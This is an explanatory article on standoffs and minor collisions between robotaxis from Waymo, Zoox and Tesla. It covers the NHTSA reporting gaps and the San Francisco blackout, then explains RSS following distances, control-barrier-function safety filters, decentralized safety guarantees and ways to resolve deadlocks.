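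Waymo confirmed the incident to Zhou, saying that "two unoccupied Waymo vehicles made minor contact at a low speed" while turning round on a congested street, and that its roadside team drove them back to the depot. Futurism's *Bumper to Bumper* describes a second video in which an apparent Waymo employee climbs into one car and backs it up. The other car then drives off by itself, but soon stops again.

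The first video shows only the aftermath, and Waymo's statement doesn't explain why the cars touched. At least one of them may have wrongly predicted the other's next movement. A car turning round in a narrow street repeatedly switches between forwards and reverse. If it is backing up at 1 m/s and abruptly changes to 1 m/s forwards, a constant-velocity estimate made just before the change is wrong by 4 metres after two seconds, almost the length of the car. Robotaxis use more sophisticated forecasting, but they still have to predict when the other car will change direction.

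The cars' identical software is another possible cause, since copies of one controller can't take different roles if the situation looks the same to each. But two cars at different stages of a turn aren't in the same situation. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San Jose State University, told Zhou that Waymo's safety systems had worked but that automated cars lack human drivers' "social instincts". He added that too much caution in tight spots can lead to indecision. This is an outside expert's interpretation, but crash data suggest that driverless cars do often stop where human drivers keep moving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars and human-driven vehicles in the United States from 2021 to 2024. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the driverless car was stationary at impact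 in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position.

An automated car can usually stop safely among human drivers, who can find a way around it, but two automated cars can both stop and block each other, as happened in the Tartu team's tests.

### Three companies' cars in Austin

In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Cybercab (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi) blocked each other on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with cars parked on both sides. The most detailed account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技. It relies on a bystander's video and includes no reply from the companies.

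The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on, and the Cybercab got caught in the standoff. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to make room by reversing. After several attempts, all three were still stuck.

This is the narrow-road problem with a third car added. If the free road was only one car wide, the Cybercab must have been behind either the Waymo or the Zoox, with the other one facing them both. Either the facing car had to back out, or the other two did, starting with the Cybercab. The Cybercab's reversing could therefore help only if the car in front of it, from another company, reversed too. But a gap between the parked cars would have given them other options, so the video doesn't prove that their software was incompatible.

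*First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) suggests more broadly that robotaxis have trouble with each other because companies trained them to cope with erratic human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. This explanation fits the cross-play results from simulations, but one standoff is weak evidence for it.

Driverless cars have only recently been able to meet on public roads. 快科技 reports that Austin is the only city where Waymo, Zoox and the Cybercab all operate. It says that Waymo has offered paid rides there since March 2025, that Zoox arrived in March 2026, and that the Cybercab opened to the public on 4 September 2026.

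About a week after the three-car standoff, a Cybercab in Austin got stuck between two Waymos. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) is based on posts by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that one Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while another came up behind. Dowling's photos show the Cybercab boxed in. The article includes no comment from either company or explanation of how the standoff ended.

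If Dowling is right, the trouble began with a driving error. Both companies' cars normally keep to the right, so they did not have conflicting conventions. Once the cars had stopped, the Cybercab had no room to reverse, and one of the Waymos had to move first. The Waymo in front may not have clearly seen the one behind the Cybercab. If so, it could have waited for the Cybercab to back up without detecting that the Cybercab was blocked.

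### Collisions in the official records

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. These reports are a better source than videos because they include crashes that nobody filmed, but the companies write the descriptions themselves.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars, in April and May 2023. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. An older report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes a collision between two Cruise vehicles in San Francisco, which was also covered in *Autonomous vehicles crash together in California* (Hard Working Trucks, 2018). Cruise's cars still carried human test drivers then, so the collision may not be evidence of how two automated controllers interact.

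Software may not be responsible for a collision even when it is driving both cars. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces Waymo's filing about a June 2025 collision in Mesa, Arizona. A Waymo was passing a stationary Waymo at about 10 km/h when a passenger in the moving car opened a door, which hit the other car's mirror. Both cars were in autonomous mode, but neither could have sensed the passenger's decision.

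Other reports involve two Waymos but not an encounter in the usual sense. In its crash data release notes, Waymo (2025) lists one in which the second Waymo was parked. In another, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, an SUV rolled backwards into one Waymo and then into a second waiting behind it, but the two Waymos didn't hit each other.

It is difficult to find all the collisions between driverless cars because NHTSA's data don't label them clearly. In the Mesa report, the field for what the car collided with contains only "SUV". Only the written description identifies the other vehicle as a Waymo, so a search of the coded fields would miss the case.

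Matching separate reports about the same crash doesn't solve the problem either. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA give all reports about one crash a common number, because the existing number is specific to each company. Jang found that the existing number sometimes links reports from different companies, but these are typically a robotaxi company and its owner or contractor reporting on the same car. After using that number to remove duplicates from the federal data up to August 2026, Jang found five more pairs of reports that referred to each other, among 2,668 distinct incidents. Jang doesn't say whether any of these pairs describes a collision between two driverless cars.

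The reporting rules also changed on 16 June 2025. Waymo explains that a crash without injuries now has to be reported if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, or if it causes less but involves only one vehicle or the company's car hit something. A driverless car that hits another should still appear in the data if it does any damage. But a standoff without contact isn't a crash, so neither Austin case would appear.

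### When one cause stops many cars

Two weeks after the December standoff, on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and caused a far larger stoppage. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

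TechSpot reports that the cars treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, the standard procedure when signals fail. But many also sent requests for help to Waymo's remote staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said a surge in these requests had delayed its responses.

The effect of a surge is easy to calculate. Suppose 1,500 cars ask for help at about the same time, each request takes two minutes, and 50 people answer them. The last car then waits an hour. If the same requests had been spread evenly over a day, there would have been about one a minute, which two or three people could handle. (These staffing figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.)

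Unlike in the standoff on the dead-end street, a Waymo at a dark junction could have stalled without meeting another driverless car. Identical software made the effect much larger because the same unusual situation led many cars to request help at once. Some Waymos may also have waited for each other at the four-way stops, but SFCTA's account doesn't separate those delays from the wait for staff.

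Smaller stoppages have had equally simple causes. In April 2024, six Waymos blocked a motorway ramp in San Francisco until human drivers got out and moved some traffic cones, according to Zhou. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on another San Francisco street. The van had apparently stopped in their lane, and they did not cross the double solid line to pass it. Each car got stuck by following a sensible rule, without having to predict what another car would do.

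### Would it help if the cars could signal to each other?

快科技 blames the three-car standoff on the companies' separate systems, which it says can't communicate or negotiate who goes first. It doesn't cite any of the companies as the source of this explanation. The accounts of the San Francisco standoffs don't report whether Waymo's cars share their plans with each other.

Robotaxis have a radio link to their own company, which human staff can use to help a stuck car. This makes them less isolated than the vehicles in the simulations, but the link can also fail. In August 2023, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped at a San Francisco junction and blocked it for 15 minutes, Smart Cities Dive reported. When several Cruise cars stalled around the city that month as people left a music festival, the company blamed overloaded wireless networks for delaying its connection to them (Tech Brew, 2023).

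Cars could signal each other directly, without remote staff, and even a very simple signal could help. In the November standoff, the Cybercab could have signalled that it had no room to reverse, which the Waymo in front may not have been able to sense. The three cars in October would also have needed a way to determine which of them should back up and in what order, so all three companies would have to adopt the same signals and the same rule for responding to them.

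Signals between cars would have done little to help in the blackout. San Francisco's response focuses on communication between companies and emergency services. SFCTA plans to use a federal grant to develop protocols for that communication, and city supervisors asked Waymo to take part.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Nobody has published a count of how often driverless cars meet without trouble, and people have no reason to post about ordinary meetings. One meeting that ended without a collision became public in February 2026, when a passenger in Austin posted that a Tesla robotaxi had avoided a Waymo that pulled out at an unexpectedly steep angle. Finviz's *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* repeated the story.

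A rough calculation shows how much unreported standoffs could change the estimated rate. Waymo was providing 450,000 paid rides a week in December 2025. If one ride in ten included a close encounter with another driverless car, there would be about 2.3 million encounters a year. Three publicised standoffs a year would then be one in almost 800,000 encounters. If only one standoff in a hundred becomes public, the rate would be about one in 8,000. The one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred figures are guesses, so the actual rate could easily lie outside this range.

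Waymo's overall safety record doesn't show how safely driverless cars deal with each other. Teoh and colleagues estimate that over about 80 million km, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas. That estimate covers all kinds of traffic, and its data end in 2024, before Austin had three robotaxi fleets. Other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. Even complete mileage figures wouldn't show how often driverless cars encounter each other, because two fleets can drive millions of kilometres in the same city and rarely meet on a narrow street.

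## Can safety be guaranteed without knowing the others' decisions?

Safety can be guaranteed without knowing the others' decisions only if there are limits on what the others may do. A driver can steer into a parked car, and nothing in the parked car's controller can prevent it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car in the middle has nowhere to go, and the only way to avoid being in that position is to stay off such roads. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone.

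Every guarantee therefore assumes a worst case, such as the hardest that the car in front will brake. A car that prepares for this worst case won't collide with the others as long as they do nothing worse, so it doesn't need to know what they have decided.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, call their version Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will never cause an accident, and that there will be no accidents if everyone follows the rules. A car that follows RSS could still be in an accident caused by someone else.

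The simplest rule covers a car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking the follower assumes. The follower takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, and during that time it may even be accelerating, at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. If the front car starts at speed $v_f$ and the follower at $v_r$, the front car stops after

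$$\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

and the follower after

$$v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}.$$

The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the lead car's, or zero if that is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the follower brakes more gently. After the cars' speeds match, the follower is the faster car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

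Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The follower covers 7.9 metres before it responds and another 34.0 metres while braking from 16.5 m/s. The front car needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 27.8 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the follower has to start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car keeps within the assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

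The proof is valid only if the assumed braking limit holds, and the follower cannot measure that limit. The table shows how the limit affects the safe gap at 15 m/s and the number of cars per hour that could use a lane if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 13.8 m | 2,950 |
| 6 m/s² | 23.2 m | 1,950 |
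| 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1,670 |
| 10 m/s² | 30.7 m | 1,540 |
| No limit | 41.9 m | 1,160 |

If the follower assumes the front car will brake at 6 m/s² but it brakes at 8, the gap is 4.7 metres too short. In the worst case, the follower hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s. If the follower only holds its speed while responding, it stops with 1.6 metres to spare, so a wrong assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. An error about the follower's own brakes matters more. If a wet road cuts its braking from 4 to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 39.2 metres, although the front car would probably brake less hard too.

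### What is reasonable to assume?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), takes up part of this idea. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must at least consider, such as how hard another car might brake.

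According to IEEE, the standard does not cover errors in sensing or prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes how developers can choose values for the assumptions and check them. Two companies could follow both documents and still choose different values. If one company assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and another company's cars sometimes brake at 8 m/s², the first company's proof doesn't hold when its cars follow the second company's.

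IEEE 2846 is still in force. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was on sale in May, and the working group expected the final version that summer. The group's eight voting members include Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla, whose Cybercab was the third car in the October standoff in Austin.

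### How a safety filter works

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets out when a car must brake. A safety filter checks each movement the learned controller chooses and changes only those that would break a safety condition. A collision penalty in training, by contrast, makes dangerous movements less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h$, which measures how far a situation is from being unsafe. For two vehicles, $h$ could be the gap between them minus a safety margin, so the situation is safe while $h \ge 0$. The filter enforces

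$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The gap may shrink, but no faster than $\alpha h$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 per second, a spare gap of 25 metres may shrink at up to 10 m/s and a spare gap of 5 metres at up to 2 m/s. Even if the vehicles always close in as fast as the condition permits, $h$ follows $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

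If the controller proposes the movement $u_{\text{raw}}$, the filter picks the permitted movement closest to it:

$$\min_u \ \|u - u_{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h + \alpha h \ge 0.$$

The filter does not change a movement that already meets the condition. It works with any controller because the proof depends on the movement the filter outputs, not on how the controller chose $u_{\text{raw}}$.

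### Splitting the burden between two vehicles

The gap between two vehicles depends on both vehicles' movements, and neither can observe what the other is about to do. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on, each proposes a speed of 2 m/s, and the safety condition lets the gap shrink at no more than 3 m/s. A central filter that received both proposals would slow each robot to 1.5 m/s. If one robot proposed only 1 m/s, the filter would change neither speed.

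Without a central filter, each robot can limit its own approach speed to half the permitted total, $\alpha h/2$, which here is 1.5 m/s. If both do so, the gap shrinks at no more than $\alpha h$, whatever each one decides within its limit. But the faster robot now has to slow to 1.5 m/s even when the other drives at 1 m/s, because without knowing the other's decision it must allow for the other using its full half.

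The guarantee also depends on the other robot keeping to its half, much as ORCA depends on the other vehicle making half of the correction. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) shows that small lapses don't accumulate. If the gap shrinks at most $\nu$ faster than the condition permits, $h$ can fall no lower than $-\nu/\alpha$, because at that point the gap can't shrink further. With a margin of 1 metre and $\alpha = 0.4$, each robot could exceed its own limit by almost 0.2 m/s indefinitely without a collision.

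The split doesn't have to be equal. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) describes an auction that assigns responsibility for each safety condition among neighbouring vehicles, so that each vehicle has fewer to enforce. The vehicles must exchange messages to run the auction, so the cars considered here can't use this method.

A filter with an equal split could have prevented nearly all overlaps among the 50 toy cars of Andrejić and Vanchurin. Each toy car chooses its velocity directly, so $h$ could be the distance between two cars' centres minus 300 units, which is slightly more than a car's diagonal. If the cars started far enough apart and each kept to its half of the condition, their rectangles would not overlap, whatever their networks had learned. The exception is a car closely surrounded by others, which has no permitted movement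 because toy cars can't stop. A car that could stop would always have a permitted movement, since standing still never breaks its half of the condition.

### When the brakes are too weak for the filter

Real cars can stop, but not instantly, and this causes a similar problem. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at the fastest speed the condition permits, $v = \alpha h$. As the gap shrinks, the car must brake at $\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 10 m/s, that means braking at 10 m/s², which a car limited to 4 m/s² can't do. The filter then has no permitted movement to choose, and the guarantee is lost. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the car can brake just hard enough, but it has to start 25 metres away, twice the distance it actually needs to stop.

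Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, consider the most serious weakness of existing filters to be that they may find no permitted movement. They point out that earlier guarantees for merging cars assume the filter will always find one. They also criticise filters that treat vehicles as discs. A disc that covers a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide has a diameter of 4.8 metres, so two cars side by side in normal lanes would count as having collided.

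Their filter uses the cars' actual rectangular outlines and looks further ahead. At each step, it predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and it permits a movement only if such a stop would still be safe afterwards. The car then always has a permitted movement, because it can continue the stop that the filter has already checked. On recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles and 115 km of driving, the filtered controllers had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

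These cars still choose their movements separately, but each one broadcasts its position, speed and route at every step, and Xu and colleagues assume that the messages arrive without delay. The filter's results therefore cover only cars that communicate by radio, even though they don't share their next decisions.

### A proof without a radio

*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) uses no messages between vehicles. Its method replaces the learned controller with a planner, but a learned controller's movements could in principle be required to pass the same safety test.

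1. Each vehicle has a circle around it, large enough for it to come to a stop inside. At the start, no two circles overlap.
2. Each vehicle picks a movement after which it can still stop inside its circle.
3. After everyone has moved, each vehicle calculates a new circle for every vehicle from the measured positions and velocities.
4. If none of the new circles overlap, everyone adopts them. Otherwise, a vehicle whose new circle overlaps another vehicle's new or old circle keeps its own old one.

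Each vehicle stays inside its own circle, and the circles never overlap, so no two vehicles collide. The vehicles don't need to exchange plans because they all apply the same rules to the same measurements and reach the same result.

Of these guarantees, this one comes closest to covering cars that can't observe each other's decisions. It requires all the vehicles to have exact measurements, follow the same rules and update at the same moment. A new vehicle may join only when its circle is clear of every other vehicle's, and must otherwise wait. A car coming round a blind corner can't wait to join, because it is already on the road.

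The circles are also too large for ordinary roads. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s would need a circle with a radius of about 17 metres, which would cover the oncoming lane. Studt and Schildbach note that other shapes are possible, so a long, narrow region along the lane might work. No vehicles collided in their simulations of 5, 10 and 20 vehicles, or in a narrow passage. But with 20 vehicles, each calculation took 0.16 seconds on average, longer than the 0.1 seconds between updates, though they hadn't optimised the program for speed.

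A vehicle that doesn't know the others' rules can try to learn them. In *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020), each robot watches the others' past movements, estimates what they will do next and avoids movements that carry too high a risk. The method still assumes that the others follow some mixture of two common strategies, and it gives a probability of safety rather than a guarantee. If every available movement is too risky, the robot takes the least risky one.

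### Can a controller learn to do without the filter?

Gadipudi and colleagues used a central filter only during training. Their robots, 30 centimetres across, had to cross a 10-metre square with obstacles, and the filter prevented every collision while they learned. The researchers then removed the filter and let each robot act on what it could sense within 2.5 or 3 metres.

With an ordinary learning algorithm, three robots crossing among four obstacles had a collision in 98% of runs. In training, the filter had corrected every dangerous movement before it could do harm, so the robots never learned that such movements were dangerous.

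Gadipudi and colleagues fixed this in two ways. Their robots learn from the corrected movements instead of the ones they proposed. Near-collisions never occur while the filter is on, so the robots also practise copying its corrections in thousands of invented ones. The resulting controllers had no collisions in 1,800 test runs, 600 with one robot and 1,200 with three. By the rule of three, the true rate with three robots could still be as high as one collision in 400 runs.

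The controllers also worked in larger groups than they had trained in. Groups of up to eight robots had no collisions. When twenty robots had random starting points and goals, 3.3% of runs had a collision. In a harder test, where the robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, collisions occurred with more than twelve robots. The researchers then tested the controllers on small drones, flying up to five at a time, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

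A theorem behind these results limits the chance of a collision according to how closely the controller copies the filter, provided that the invented near-collisions cover the situations the controller later meets. For robots that need time to change speed, as cars do, errors from the length of a time step can use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests. In each test, all the robots ran the same controller, so the tests are not evidence about robots trained separately.

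### Safe for ever and stuck

None of these conditions requires a vehicle to reach its destination. Engineers distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, from progress or liveness, which means that something good eventually does. For example, two cars that stop permanently are safe but make no progress.

Suppose two filtered cars meet in a lane with no room to pass. The spare gap $h$ between them starts at 40 metres. Each car would drive at 5 m/s without its filter, which limits its approach speed to half of $0.4h$. They drive normally until the spare gap is 25 metres, when the filters start to slow them. Ten seconds later the gap is 46 centimetres, and after another ten seconds it is less than one centimetre. The cars never touch or pass each other. The filters don't make them back up, because each filter chooses the permitted movement closest to driving forwards, which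 is standing still.

RSS leads to the same result. Suppose car A and car B from the narrow-road example are 40 metres apart, each driving towards the other at 10 m/s. With the earlier response time, acceleration and own braking, the safe distance is 43.8 metres, so both should already be braking. Once they have stopped too close together, neither may move closer. Each may reverse, but the rules don't require either to.

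Studt and Schildbach state that their method does not guarantee that a vehicle will reach its destination or avoid a deadlock. Gadipudi and colleagues tested an older method that rewards robots for staying well clear of the filter's limits. With three robots and four obstacles, at most 12% of the robots reached their goals, because every route through the crowd passed close to an obstacle or another robot.

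Their own controllers have a milder version of the same trade-off. With 16 robots, a controller that only copied the filter's corrections had a collision in 2% of runs, and 93% of its robots arrived. Adding a reward for reaching the goal raised arrivals to almost 100%, but also raised collisions to 7%.

Some methods predict deadlocks and act to prevent them. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) measures how symmetric an encounter is from the angle between two robots' relative position and relative velocity. If the robots are heading for a standoff, it changes their speed by the smallest amount that will prevent it. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator to determine when a barrier-function controller should start resolving a deadlock. A small change of speed works at a crossing, where one car only has to arrive clearly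 before the other, but no combination of forward speeds helps when two cars meet in a lane too narrow for both.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) derives conditions that guarantee robots passing through a shared zone won't all come to a stop. But each robot's calculation includes the other robots' control inputs, which the cars here can't observe.

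### Ways out of a standoff

**Random waiting.** Each car could wait for a random time and then back up, unless the other has already started. Suppose both pick a time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a car needs half a second to notice that the other is moving. They start too close together with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.5}{10}\right)^2 \approx 0.10.$$

If an attempt fails, the cars can try again, and the chance of failing twice is about 1%. On average, the first car moves after 3.3 seconds. Picking a delay from a range of only 2 seconds would save time, but 44% of attempts would fail.

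Qi and colleagues object that random disturbances don't guarantee a solution and may break safety conditions. Making the random choice before the filter avoids breaking those conditions, because the filter then checks it like any other movement. A solution still isn't guaranteed in theory, but the chance of failure shrinks quickly with each attempt. A more practical difficulty is that the other car has to respond sensibly, and a car from another company may wait for a human to help.

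**Priority rules.** A rule such as giving way to the car on the right takes no time and works between cars from different companies if they follow the same traffic law. It can fail when the cars disagree about which has priority, as in the corridor test described earlier. It can also fail when every car applies it correctly. If four cars reach a four-way junction together, each has another on its right, so all four wait.

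A car shouldn't rely on having right of way to keep it safe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes the principle that right of way "is given, not taken", so a car with a green light still has to brake for one that is stuck in the junction. With a safety filter beneath the learned policy, a mistake about right of way leads to a standoff instead of a crash.

When two cars meet in a lane too narrow for both, one has to back up, and waiting times and priority rules only determine which one. A car can back up only if the road behind it is clear, which it wasn't for the Cybercab between two Waymos in Austin. Controllers also need to practise reversing, but a reward for moving forwards discourages it.

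A remote operator who can see through both cars' cameras can resolve almost any standoff, including ones that no rule anticipates. But this requires a working connection and a free operator, and Waymo had too few free operators during the San Francisco blackout. If the cars belong to different companies, each may have its own operator, and neither operator may know what the other will decide.

These methods work best together, and only the filter has to work every time. A priority rule can settle most encounters immediately, random waiting can break ties, and remote staff can handle the rest.

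### What the critics say

One objection is that the assumptions will sometimes be false. A front car may brake harder than the limit, or a human driver may not do their share to avoid a collision. Defenders of RSS accept this, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a rule that a car must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if the other driver broke the rules first. This rule makes the car safer in practice, but it isn't part of the guarantee, because the car may have no such way to avoid the accident.

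Sensors are a bigger problem, because a proof about measured positions doesn't cover a car that the sensors missed. No reasonable margin makes up for a missed car, but a slightly larger margin is enough for small measurement errors. In the following example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated gap 1.8 metres too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours. Testing this directly would take about 50 billion km of driving, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They argue that a car should therefore have at least two independent sensing systems. If the systems fail independently, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours, and both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Around 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to check each system. But the calculation assumes that the failures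 are independent, and if heavy rain or low sun affects both systems, they will fail together much more often than once in a billion hours.

The third complaint is that the safe distances are too cautious. At 15 m/s, a gap of 28 metres leaves room for several cars, and each time a driver cuts in, the automated car has to drop back. Mobileye's researchers designed RSS to avoid overly defensive driving, and *Vision Zero* (2019) likewise says that safe distances should come from reasonable assumptions, not from the worst that is physically possible. In the table above, assuming a limit of 8 m/s² instead of none lets 44% more cars use the lane. The roundabout results of Xu and colleagues are better evidence that a filter needn't slow traffic down, but those cars had radios.

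A cautious car may also get hit from behind. Suppose a human driver follows an automated car at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the human stops just under 2 metres behind it. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the human hits it. Under RSS, the human would be responsible for following too closely, but this doesn't prevent the crash.

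This is a reason to prefer filters that change a movement slightly and early over ones that replace it with an emergency stop. Xu and colleagues report that their filter used full braking far less often than existing ones. A large gap in front also helps because it gives the automated car room to brake gently, but the car cannot control the gap behind it.
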